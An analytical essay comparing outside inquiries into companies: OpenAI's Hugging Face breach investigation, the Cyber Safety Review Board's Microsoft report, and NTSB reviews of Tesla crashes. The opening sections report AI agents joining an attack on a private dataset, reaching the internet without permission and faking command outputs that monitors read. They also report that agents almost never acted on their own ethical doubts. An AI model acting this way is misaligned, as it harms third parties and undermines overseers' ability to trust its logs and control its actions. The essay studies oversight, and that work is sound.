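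The investigators and OpenAI seem to contradict each other about falsified records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked the output of commands in about 7% of the transcripts. In one case, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead. OpenAI states in its technical report that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both could be right if the monitors read different records from those OpenAI gave the investigators. OpenAI may also consider a log unaffected if it accurately records a false output.

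The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, so they may have done no harm. But OpenAI now relies heavily on monitoring, and says its current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That claim is less reassuring if agents can alter the record of their own actions. OpenAI could settle the question by saying exactly which records its monitors read.

The figures on impossible tasks also don't fully agree. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the 898 tasks, or about 270 to 360, can't be solved in the intended way. OpenAI says that its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 tasks. On these figures, its models had found the right flag for about 70 to 160 supposedly impossible tasks. The creators' estimate may be too high. But OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check how an agent got the flag, so some of those successes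 may have been earlier cheating that nobody noticed.

Both reports also describe an agent that proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and another that vetoed the idea as social engineering. OpenAI presents this as a sign that some ethical limits survived. Wijk and colleagues put more weight on how rarely such concerns changed what the agents did. Of the 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% joined the attack. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

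OpenAI's most damaging admissions concern its own staff. In late May, a team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The technical report says only that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but the summary says "should have", which comes much closer to admitting fault.

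These admissions are credible because they are embarrassing. But OpenAI doesn't explain why the May observation never reached the people who handled the July alert, and the agreed scope prevented the investigators from finding out.

### Two reports or one agreed finding

Readers can see the contradiction about falsified records because OpenAI and the investigators wrote separately. If both had needed to sign a joint text, they would probably have settled on a vaguer sentence, and nobody else would have known about the contradiction. A joint text would also have given OpenAI something like the veto that a losing state had under GATT.

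On the other hand, nobody has to settle a disagreement between two reports. Negotiating a single finding might have made both sides open the same log files and work out who was right. With two reports, OpenAI and its critics can each go on citing their own version.

The two inquiries were also not fully separate. OpenAI read and commented on the investigators' drafts for more than three weeks, but the investigators never saw OpenAI's report. Both sides used AI models to read OpenAI's records, and OpenAI says the outsiders' work informed its own analysis. The reports' agreement, for example on how rarely agents tried to deceive people, is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent inquiries would be.

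Alternatively, the outside investigators could publish first, and the company would then have to answer each finding by a fixed date. It could still disagree, but it would have to say which findings it rejected and why.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the three employees who later wrote to its safety bodies. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni says he also worked on the investigation.

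OpenAI's first statement said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him, without details or anything in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor how AI agents reason. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property and calls the dismissals "pretextual".

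On 9 October OpenAI replied in a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not describe the breach, and said a public exchange would not be productive. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also didn't say whether it had told the three researchers what the breach was.

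Everyone involved has a reason to give a slanted account. The researchers need their reputations to find other work, and they want OpenAI to keep working with METR. OpenAI had just promised to admit more outside evaluators and would look insincere if it had punished people for talking to those evaluators.

The two accounts overlap, though, because both concern dealings with outside organisations, and the dispute is partly about whether the researchers went further than their jobs allowed. Korbak may have given METR something he wasn't authorised to share, and OpenAI may also have punished him more harshly because he was a critic. OpenAI can fairly point out that it employs plenty of other critics. To tell whether the stated reason was a pretext, outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI would have dismissed a quieter employee for the same conduct.

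OpenAI holds most of the facts that would help. It knows what information the researchers allegedly mishandled and who received it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that press reports had identified neither. OpenAI also has any instructions it gave Korbak about dealing with METR, the date its investigation began, and records of how it treated other employees who broke the same rules. A dated letter, if one exists, would disprove Korbak's claim that OpenAI gave him nothing in writing.

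OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. An employer with good grounds for a dismissal would often do the same, so its public silence is weak evidence of who is right. But Balesni has invited the company to write to the three directly, which would not expose anyone's private affairs. If OpenAI declined, privacy would no longer be a good explanation for its silence, though its lawyers might still fear a lawsuit.

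The researchers could also describe in general terms what they told METR, although going into detail might break the confidentiality rules they deny having broken. None of them answered NPR's requests for an interview, according to KJZZ. METR could confirm what it received from them, if it was the organisation involved, but it has an interest in keeping its access to OpenAI.

The dismissals may make the next inquiry harder even if OpenAI was justified. Wijk and colleagues depended on employees willing to explain the data and point out what was missing. An employee who doesn't know why Korbak lost his job can't tell which answers are safe to give, and will probably give fewer. A company could reduce that fear by agreeing in writing, before an inquiry starts, that staff may answer any question within its scope.

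### Evaluators who stay inside the company

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company would let outside evaluators such as METR verify that it keeps its safety commitments and assess how well its models are aligned. Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI said in its statement of 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce the details in the coming weeks. It described the assessors as "embedded", meaning they would work within the company on a continuing basis.

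Evaluators already embedded at OpenAI could have seen evidence that was gone by the time the Hugging Face investigators arrived. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July while repairing its systems, and the main model was out of use by the end of the month. The first warnings came in May, during training, and embedded evaluators could have caught them only if their access covered training and internal tests. A review of upcoming products might not include a model like this one, which OpenAI never meant to release.

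The right to publish will be harder to negotiate for a permanent evaluator than it was for a six-day inquiry, because someone who stays for a year will see more trade secrets. The Hugging Face terms offer a partial model. The company could redact secrets, and the evaluator could say publicly when the company had removed something important. The evaluator would also need to publish on its own schedule, or the company could delay a critical report until after a launch.

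The company's power to end the arrangement could undermine both these rights. Wijk and colleagues admit that concern about future invitations influenced their decisions, even though METR had taken no payment. If the new contracts pay evaluators, the evaluators will have more to lose by offending the company. An evaluator that works with several developers would depend less on any one of them, but each developer might then share less for fear that its secrets would reach a rival.

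Korbak and Balesni both worry that OpenAI will use their dismissal as an excuse to cut ties with METR. If OpenAI chose other assessors, that would fit their account, but it would also fit OpenAI's if METR had received confidential material. Outsiders could judge such a decision more easily if the contract required several months' notice, a public reason for ending the arrangement, and a final report that the company could not block.

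## The US Cyber Safety Review Board and its report on Microsoft

OpenAI agreed in advance which questions outsiders could investigate about the Hugging Face attack. Microsoft had no such control when the US Cyber Safety Review Board examined a 2023 break-in to its email service, though it could have declined to answer. President Joe Biden created the board by executive order in May 2021 to study major cyberattacks and recommend improvements. It was loosely modeled on the agency that investigates American plane crashes. Its members included government officials and executives of technology and security companies, so a member could easily work for a rival of the company under review.

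### Members, conflicts and powers

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in July 2024 that the board had 15 unpaid members, eight from government agencies and seven from the private sector. The board was part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and its chair, Robert Silvers, was a senior DHS official. The director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) appointed the standing members.

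CISA's short guide, *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), explains the board's rules on conflicts of interest. Private-sector members served in a personal capacity, and all members disclosed their finances. Members had to withdraw from a review if it examined their employer's or a competitor's products, or if they had a financial interest in it. Career ethics lawyers at DHS, rather than the members, decided when someone had to withdraw. The lawyers could also exclude a member from only part of a review.

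The board based its findings on interviews, briefings and written answers. The guide mentions procedures to protect the integrity of findings after a recusal but doesn't describe them, and it gives no quorum or voting threshold. The board could only advise, and it couldn't compel anyone to give evidence.

About 100 companies and other organisations helped with the first two reviews. Silvers acknowledged in *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview, that some victim companies had refused to help. DHS therefore asked Congress to give the board limited subpoena power. Each subpoena would have needed the votes of a supermajority of the government members. Private-sector members would have had no vote, whether or not they had a stake in the case.

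### Who reviewed Microsoft

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) lists 12 members who took part. Eight were officials from DHS, CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the departments of Justice and Defense. The other four were from the board's seven private-sector members.

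| Private-sector member | Employer | Part in the Microsoft review |
|---|---|---|
| Heather Adkins | Google | Stood aside |
| Katie Moussouris | Luta Security | Stood aside |
| Wendi Whitmore | Palo Alto Networks | Stood aside |
| Dmitri Alperovitch | Silverado Policy Accelerator | Deputy chair |
| Jerry Davis | Truist Bank | Member |
| Chris Novak | Verizon | Member |
| Tony Sager | Center for Internet Security | Member |

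ProPublica counted three recusals among the board's private-sector members but named only Adkins. Moussouris and Whitmore are almost certainly the other two, because neither took part in the review and Potomac Officers Club's *DHS, CISA Name New Cyber Safety Review Board Members* lists both among those leaving the board in May 2024.

Silvers said that Adkins, the board's usual deputy chair, recused herself because Google competes directly with Microsoft, and that Alperovitch replaced her for that review. By July, ProPublica was describing her as vice chair again. Three government members also stood aside, two from the Office of the National Cyber Director and one from the FBI, and a colleague from each agency took over. DHS declined to explain why.

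Nobody replaced the three private-sector members, so the government's share of the board rose from eight in 15 to eight in 12. If findings needed a two-thirds majority, the officials could have adopted any of them without private-sector votes. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, suggests letting the board add temporary voting members, since people with the right expertise often have ties to the companies involved. Jeff Greene led the White House team that drafted Biden's order and later served on the board.

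### The rival's conflict

A Microsoft employee on the board would have had a reason to soften the report, whereas Adkins, an executive who runs security engineering at Google, had a reason to make it harsher, since criticism might send Microsoft's customers to Google. She could also have learned in confidence how Microsoft protects its systems. Members weren't allowed to share such information with their employers, but she would still have known it while doing her job at Google.

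Google still influenced the review as a witness. Google, Amazon's cloud business and Oracle were among the 20 organisations that briefed the board. The board relied on what these three companies said about their own security when it found that Microsoft lacked protections its competitors had. The report also leaves many of its sources anonymous, so readers can't tell what else came from rivals. But rivals' bias can't explain many of the most damaging facts, because they came from Microsoft's own briefings.

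Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told Congress it was a mistake to put a reviewed company's competitors on the board. Adkins's withdrawal resolves much of this complaint. Alperovitch's position is less clear, because he co-founded CrowdStrike, which sells security tools, as Microsoft does, and also briefed the board. The report lists only his current affiliation, so readers can't tell whether he still had a financial interest in CrowdStrike, though the ethics lawyers should have known.

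By January 2025, TechTarget was listing Davis as a senior security executive at Microsoft. His later job doesn't show that he favoured the company during the review, and the report criticised Microsoft. But a disclosure of current income and assets wouldn't reveal that a member hoped to work for the company under review.

### How the intruders got in

When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a piece of data that proves who they are, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who obtains the key can forge tokens. Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, obtained a key that Microsoft had created in 2016.

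Microsoft had planned to retire that key in March 2021. But it stopped replacing keys of this type that year, after its manual replacement process contributed to a major outage, and it had no system to warn staff about old keys. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made it work for business and government accounts too. This gave the group access to almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

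From May 2023 the group broke into about 500 personal accounts and accounts at 22 organisations. Its targets included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and it took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June, using an alert it had built from a detailed activity log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence.

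### The findings and the uncorrected blog post

The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. It gave seven grounds for the second conclusion, including Microsoft's avoidable errors, its reliance on a customer to notice the break-in, and its failure to detect a compromised laptop from an acquired company before the laptop joined its network.

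Two of the other grounds are weaker, and the conclusion would hold without them. One was a Russian intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, which the board hadn't investigated. The other was the importance of Microsoft's products, which is a reason to hold the company to a high standard but isn't evidence that it fell short.

The board also criticised what Microsoft told the public. On 6 September 2023 the company said in a blog post that Storm-0558 had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when it fails. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence that any crash dump contained the key, and told the board so in November. But it didn't correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly and eight days before the board finished its report.

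Microsoft at first told the board that the errors were "not material". It later said it would decide whether to update the post when its investigation ended, and that explaining its deliberations would reveal confidential legal advice. The board thought the errors mattered, because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause could also assume it had fixed the problem. Microsoft was testing 46 theories about the theft and may have hoped to publish a better explanation, but it could have withdrawn the original one in a sentence while it kept investigating.

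Despite this delay, the board praised Microsoft's "full cooperation" with the review. The company had been candid with the board while leaving its customers with a false account. The board would have missed this problem if it had seen only Microsoft's public statements.

When the review ended, Microsoft still didn't know how the group got the key, partly because it lacked the necessary logs. In Milgrom's model, outsiders find a company's silence harder to interpret when it may have no records to hand over. The board recommended that cloud companies keep logs of access to such keys for at least two years after a key expires. A company that did so could no longer blame its silence on missing records.

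### Microsoft's acceptance

Smith (2024) accepted responsibility for every issue in the report "without equivocation or hesitation" in *Microsoft's Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection*, his written testimony for a House committee hearing on 13 June. He apologised to those affected and agreed that stronger steps would have prevented the attacks. He said 16 of the board's 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft and that the company was acting on all 16. He accepted responsibility again under oath.

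Customers with a grievance could quote Microsoft's admission against it, and Smith said the promised security work was using the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers. The company may have needed to do much of that work anyway, since another break-in on this scale could have lost it far more business.

Disputing the report might have harmed Microsoft more than accepting it. In *House Committee Hearing to Assess Microsoft's Cybersecurity Shortfalls* (Miller, 2024), a transcript of the hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, put Microsoft's share of the federal government's productivity software at an estimated 85%. He said that a reported 25–30% of its government revenue came from contracts awarded without competition. He also warned that companies that obstructed the board would face scrutiny and hasten proposals to give it stronger powers. The board couldn't fine Microsoft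 for accepting the findings, and the company would have struggled to contest many of the facts because it had supplied them itself.

In the earlier invented example, parties at fault were five times as likely to accept a finding as parties not at fault, so acceptance raised the probability of fault from 80% to 95%. Suppose instead that a supplier this dependent on government goodwill accepts 90% of the time when it is at fault and 60% of the time when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and acceptance raises the probability from 80% to only about 86%. Smith's statement therefore adds fairly little to findings that already had good support.

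Microsoft's private admission in November 2023 is probably better evidence. Microsoft told the board that the company's blog post was wrong, which gave its reviewers something new to criticize, and it had no obvious reward for doing so. It may have expected them to find out anyway, in which case it had less to lose by admitting the error.

Microsoft had been less forthcoming about an earlier attack. In 2020 Russian hackers got into US government agencies through SolarWinds, a software company, and also used a flaw in a Microsoft product. At the hearing, Thompson said that Microsoft had denied to the Senate in 2021 that the hackers had exploited any Microsoft vulnerability. ProPublica reported that the company had known about the flaw for years and refused to fix it. Microsoft accepted fault only in the case that a public body had examined. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest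 that its acceptance depended partly on what others could prove.

### Whether Microsoft kept its promises

Most of the public evidence about Microsoft's progress comes from the company and from people involved in the review. Smith testified that Microsoft was moving its keys to a more secure system and had made "significant progress" on replacing them automatically. Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. Silvers welcomed the company's plan to carry out every recommendation, which was still only a plan when he spoke in May 2024.

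Rob Joyce, who had represented the National Security Agency on the board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its security. He was writing less than three weeks after the board finished its report, so he can't have been judging the completed improvements. In September 2025, Greene called the company's changes commendable and pointed to a memo in which the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security over other priorities. An outsider would need to inspect Microsoft's systems to know whether staff had done so.

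All three men had helped with the review and would like to think it made a difference. As a better test, the board had proposed that CISA check every year which security practices the major cloud companies were following, publish the results, and name any company that refused to provide information. Anyone could then see a refusal and easily compare it with competitors' answers.

Microsoft's conduct soon after the report was mixed. The board had asked it to consider giving security work priority over new features. In May 2024, the month it expanded its security programme, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that regularly saves images of a user's screen. Security and privacy experts objected, and in June Microsoft changed its release plans. It responded quickly, but a company that put security first would probably have dealt with the problem before announcing the feature.

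Other reviewers have found Microsoft less cooperative. The Washington Examiner's *Biden officials who backed Microsoft software breached by China* reports that federal auditors spent years examining the company's cloud service for government customers and claimed Microsoft repeatedly failed to provide crucial security information. The auditors also saw a possible conflict of interest because Microsoft paid the outside assessors who had first cleared the service.

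### The SolarWinds review that never took place

Biden ordered the board to review the SolarWinds attack first, but it never did. The heads of DHS and CISA instead assigned it to review a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. The board's second review covered Lapsus$, a hacking group that extorted money from companies. In *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents*, Wheeler called the Log4j report clear and helpful but wanted the board to examine events with more impact.

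Silvers told ProPublica that others had already "closely studied" SolarWinds, and that the board should focus where it could still learn a lot. He also said the White House had agreed that the board should start with Log4j. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, initially found that the board had not fulfilled its instructions. DHS objected that the order's 90-day deadline could not be met and that a new review would duplicate earlier work.

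The auditors then changed their conclusion and declared the instruction "fully implemented". They relied on the Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes, and on an unpublished White House review that they hadn't seen, though they had interviewed people who worked on it. Neither gave the public an account of Microsoft's part in the attack.

Senator Ron Wyden suspected another motive, because a SolarWinds review would have had to document "serious negligence by the U.S. government" and officials held most of the board's seats. His suspicion is more plausible because only the president, the DHS secretary or the CISA director could assign a review, and CISA is responsible for the security of civilian federal agencies, which were among the victims. The recusal rules applied to members once a review began, so they did not cover the interests of the officials who decided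 whether to begin one.

Choosing Log4j is weak evidence for either explanation, because the flaw was recent and serious. Greene thinks Lapsus$ was a poor subject because the industry already knew the group well and had published a lot about it. If existing research was a good reason to skip SolarWinds, as Silvers argued, it should also have counted against Lapsus$. This makes the officials' stated reason less convincing, but it doesn't prove that they were protecting themselves.

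The Microsoft review does little to answer Wyden's criticism either. It examined an attack on federal agencies, but the main failures were those of a supplier, Microsoft, and the review reflected well on the State Department. The board also found gaps in federal security requirements for cloud services, but described them in much milder language than it used about Microsoft.

Wyden also argued that proper oversight might have prevented the 2023 intrusion. DHS replied that the two attacks were quite different and that a SolarWinds review wouldn't necessarily have found the later weaknesses. The department is probably right about the specific key, but ProPublica's reporting suggests that a review could have found the same neglect of security at Microsoft at least a year earlier. In Senate testimony given before the Microsoft report came out, Herr (2024) discussed how to make the board independent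 of conflicts of interest in both industry and government. The board's recusal rules dealt mainly with conflicts in industry.

### The dismissal of the members

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the acting head of DHS dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* notes that dismissed members could reapply. The order stopped the investigation, but because it covered every committee, it is weak evidence that the new administration wanted to stop this investigation in particular.

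Companies had already been wary of the Salt Typhoon review. Greene, who was then at CISA, recalls that victims feared the agency would give the board whatever they shared while seeking help with the attack. He spent months assuring them that it wouldn't. That fear might have led even a company with nothing to hide to withhold information, so he wants the board's staff to move out of CISA.

By September 2025 the administration had appointed no new members, according to Greene, but it had kept the executive order that created the board. New appointments could revive the board, but unless Congress or the administration changed its powers, it would again depend on officials to choose its cases and on companies to volunteer evidence.

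## Crash investigations: Tesla, and air accident findings that states rejected

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a loose model for the cyber board, invites manufacturers to help establish the facts when it investigates their products, but excludes them from the analysis and the vote. It also publishes its recommendations and grades the replies, so outsiders can compare how several companies respond to the same request.

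### The party system

Each year the NTSB investigates roughly 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents, plus about 500 accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency does this with about 400 employees by designating other organisations as "parties" to an investigation. The Federal Aviation Administration is a party by law. The NTSB chooses the others, accepting only organisations that can contribute expertise, such as the manufacturer or operator.

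Parties send technical staff, and the NTSB bars lawyers, insurers and anyone representing claimants. It describes participation as a privilege that "confers no rights". Each representative signs an agreement stating that they are there to help the investigation, not to prepare for litigation. Only the NTSB may release information about the accident during the investigation, and a party that breaks this rule can lose its party status.

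A party may also submit its own proposed findings, so a manufacturer can argue openly that somebody else was to blame. But the NTSB's staff write the analysis, and its presidentially appointed members vote on the cause. In the terms used for AI boards, a manufacturer participates fully in gathering evidence but is recused from the decision.

RAND, a research organisation, reviewed this system for the NTSB in *Safety in the Skies* (1999). Its main criticism was that the companies most useful as parties are often the ones that victims' families will sue, so they have a reason to steer investigators away from their own mistakes. The NTSB relies on these companies most heavily when an accident is technically complex. RAND recommended that the NTSB draw more on independent experts, for example from universities and government laboratories, but did not propose abolishing the system.

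The NTSB replies that the party system is the most effective way to investigate transport accidents. Its March 2026 report on two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free driving system, BlueCruise, gives some support to both sides. The NTSB needed Ford technicians to retrieve and decrypt the cars' data, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier. Without that help, the investigators could not even have established that BlueCruise was on.

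The main BlueCruise recorder held no data on one of the crashes, in San Antonio, and Ford suggested that the car might have lost electrical power. Police photographs and video showed its hazard lights still flashing afterwards. The investigators never found out why the recorder failed, but the police evidence let them see a problem with Ford's explanation. RAND's proposal would make such checks more common, though investigators would still need Ford's help.

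The system doesn't seem to prevent the NTSB from blaming parties. California's transport department and highway patrol were both parties to the Mountain View investigation, and the NTSB found that failings at both had made the driver's injuries worse.

### How Tesla lost its party status

On 23 March 2018 Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, died when his Tesla Model X left its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering. The NTSB made Tesla a party to its investigation.

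Tesla gave its own account within days. Fox Business' *Tesla, NTSB clash over fatal car crash probe* reports that the company blamed driver error in a blog post on 30 March and again in a later statement. In the post, Tesla said that earlier in the drive Huang had received several visual warnings and one audible warning to put his hands on the wheel.

The car's data, which the NTSB published two years later in its *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), support that sentence but show that the warnings came well before the crash. Autopilot gave two visual warnings and one audible one. It gave none in the last 15 minutes, although Huang's hands left the wheel several times for more than 10 seconds. In the last minute, it detected no force on the wheel 43% of the time. A reader of Tesla's post could easily have thought Huang ignored alarms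 just before he died. Tesla chose accurate facts that favoured it, as the salesperson does in Milgrom's model, and the agreement's limits on publication exist partly to prevent this.

Tesla and the NTSB disagree about how Tesla's participation ended. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, gave the board's version in a letter to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, dated 12 April. According to the NTSB (2018), Sumwalt telephoned Musk on 6 April, mentioned an earlier release of crash data by Tesla, and warned that the board typically removes parties that break its rules. Musk said Tesla wanted to stay. On about 10 April Tesla issued another press statement without consulting the NTSB, which considered the statement incomplete and speculative about the cause. Sumwalt told Musk the next day that Tesla was no longer a party, and later said that Musk hung up on him.

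Tesla said it had withdrawn from the investigation on Tuesday 10 April, before that call. It said it wanted to correct misleading claims about Autopilot without waiting a year or more for the investigation to end, and accused the NTSB of caring more about headlines than safety. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, wrote that Tesla withdrew to try to pre-empt its removal.

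The NTSB's version has better support. Sumwalt set it down within a day, in a letter meant for the public file, and described conversations that Musk could have contradicted. A dated notice of withdrawal from 10 April would support Tesla, but Sumwalt mentions none in the letter. In both versions, Tesla would not keep quiet until the investigation ended. This is little evidence of whether Autopilot was at fault, because a company would want to answer bad publicity whether its product was sound or defective.

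After Tesla lost party status, its general counsel's office kept answering the investigators' technical questions, so the loss of status was not a refusal to disclose either. However, the NTSB was now getting its answers through lawyers, whom it excludes from the party system. Tesla also remained a party to investigations of two other crashes in California, according to the NTSB statement in Auto Connected Car's *Tesla Banned from NTSB Investigation of TeslaX Fatal Crash Due to Violations* (2018).

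In February 2020 the NTSB concluded that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of limits in its vision software. Huang had not reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot, and the car's poor monitoring of his attention had contributed. Tesla had therefore been right that Huang was inattentive. The NTSB also agreed with Tesla's immediate claim that a damaged crash cushion had made the impact worse. A crash 11 days earlier had crushed the cushion, and Huang would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it in time.

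### The 2017 recommendations and how the NTSB grades replies

Tesla had by then left two NTSB recommendations unanswered for more than two years. The NTSB made them after a crash in May 2016 near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck and the Tesla's driver died. On 28 September 2017 it sent them to BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Tesla, Volkswagen and Volvo, which all made cars with "Level 2" automation. Level 2 systems can steer and control speed but need constant supervision by the driver.

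Recommendation H-17-41 asked them to add safeguards that stop drivers from using such a system in conditions it wasn't designed for. Autopilot, for example, was meant for highways with a central divider and no cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on almost anywhere it could detect lane markings. H-17-42 asked for a better way to sense whether the driver was paying attention. Autopilot judged this by the force on the steering wheel. During the Williston trip, it was active for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds in total.

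The NTSB can't order anyone to follow a recommendation. It asks for a reply, normally within 90 days, and gives each recommendation a public grade. "Open" means that the NTSB is still pursuing the matter and "closed" means that it has stopped. The rest of the grade records what it thinks of the response. These examples come from its 2020 and 2026 reports:

| Grade | Recipient | What the recipient did |
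|---|---|---|
| Open, await response | Tesla, until February 2020 | Sent no official reply |
| Open, acceptable response | California's transport agency | Began to fix its slow repairs of roadside safety equipment |
| Open, unacceptable response | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator | Replied that it had no plans to check carmakers' safeguards |
| Closed, acceptable action, superseded | NHTSA | Researched standards for driver monitoring, which a newer recommendation now covers |
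| Closed, unacceptable action, no response received | SAE International, an engineering standards body | Did not reply or help NHTSA write those standards |

The grades separate unfinished tasks from abandoned ones, but they show less clearly how a recipient refused. The NTSB gave NHTSA "open, unacceptable response" for explaining why it would not act, and later gave Tesla the same grade for not answering. A new recommendation can also start with that grade, as in 2026, when the NTSB again asked NHTSA to require carmakers to record data about Level 2 systems and NHTSA had failed to act on the earlier versions. Readers need the correspondence to tell whether a recipient refused to concur, refused to act or ignored the letter.

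The NTSB also grades compliance with its own advice, so a poor grade could sometimes reflect a poor recommendation. A recipient that thinks so can put its objections in writing for readers to judge. Tesla could easily have done this, but it did not reply.

### Five replies and one silence

Five of the six carmakers told the NTSB what they were doing about the recommendations. Sumwalt said at the board's February 2020 meeting that only Tesla had failed to respond, according to KQED's *Apple Engineer Killed in Tesla Crash Was Playing Smartphone Game, NTSB Says*. The board then repeated both recommendations to Tesla and reclassified them as "open, unacceptable response".

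Sumwalt's successor, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Musk on 25 October 2021 that she was "deeply concerned" that Tesla still hadn't answered. The year before, an NTSB spokesman had said that most recipients reply within the 90 days and that ignoring a recommendation completely was "not the norm", according to BloombergQuint's *Tesla Scolded for Not Responding to NTSB Safety Guidance*.

The NTSB had still not closed either recommendation in 2026. In its March report, it graded H-17-42 acceptable for five carmakers and unacceptable for a sixth, unnamed but almost certainly Tesla. That grade doesn't prove that Tesla has remained silent since 2021, because an inadequate reply would get the same grade. In August the NTSB's web page *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still listed both recommendations without a closing date, though it gave one for a related recommendation from the same investigation.

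This comparison is unusually informative because the six companies received the same text on the same date and had similar interests. All sold Level 2 systems, and all would have had to pay for extra sensors or restrict a feature customers liked. None would have wanted to write anything an injured driver's lawyer could quote. If those interests were enough to produce silence, several of the six should have been silent, so something particular to Tesla must explain the difference.

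Tesla may have stayed silent because it had no good answer. Suppose that a carmaker with a good answer stays silent 5% of the time, and one without a good answer 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 4, so an outsider who started at even odds would think it 80% likely that Tesla lacked a good answer. But if there is also a 50% chance that hostility to the NTSB would have kept Tesla silent whatever its answer, the two rates become 52.5% and 60%. The ratio drops to about 1.1, and the silence is almost no evidence that Tesla lacked a good answer.

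Musk has quarrelled with the NTSB and other public bodies, which could explain why the silence continued but probably not why it began. A reply was due within 90 days, by the end of December 2017, more than three months before Sumwalt removed Tesla from the Mountain View investigation.

Tesla also had a possible excuse for not replying that the other five lacked. The recommendations arose from the death of a Tesla driver, and all four Level 2 crashes that the NTSB investigated between 2016 and 2019 involved Teslas. A reply from BMW was a routine letter about future products, but one from Tesla could have looked like an admission about a past product. Federal law keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages, but Tesla's lawyers may have doubted that it would protect the company's own letters. That is a fair reason to reply cautiously, but a weaker one for not replying at all, since Tesla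 had already told the investigators much of what it thought.

Silence does not always have a commercial motive. The US Department of Transportation had not answered a recommendation from the same investigation by February 2020, and SAE International never answered one from 2020. Neither had car sales to protect. Some recipients probably just neglect to reply, though that is harder to believe after the NTSB has repeated the request in a published report and written to the chief executive.

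### What Tesla said and did instead

Tesla's answers during the Mountain View investigation are better evidence than its silence, because outsiders can check them. Tesla said in response to recommendation H-17-41 that limits on where a system may operate don't apply to Level 2 systems, since the driver decides where to use them. It also said Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive.

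That argument depends on how drivers behave. The NTSB asked Tesla for any studies of drivers' habits with Autopilot, and the company's lawyer replied that it had no such analysis and relied on sources such as customer complaints, service visits and engineering experience. Research by others has repeatedly found that people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely fails. In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in Delray Beach, Florida, when his car hit a truck crossing a road that didn't meet Autopilot's stated conditions, much as in the Williston crash. Tesla's objection to H-17-41 was specific, but it relied on an assumption about drivers that the company had not tested and that the crashes contradicted.

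Tesla did more about H-17-42. Autopilot had allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel for up to three minutes on some highways. In June 2018 Tesla shortened this to 60 seconds at 25 mph and 10 seconds at 90 mph. In 2021 it began using a camera inside the car to check whether drivers were paying attention, a method the NTSB had suggested in 2017. Tesla had partly acted on the recommendation without replying to it, so an outsider would have been wrong to take its silence as a refusal to act.

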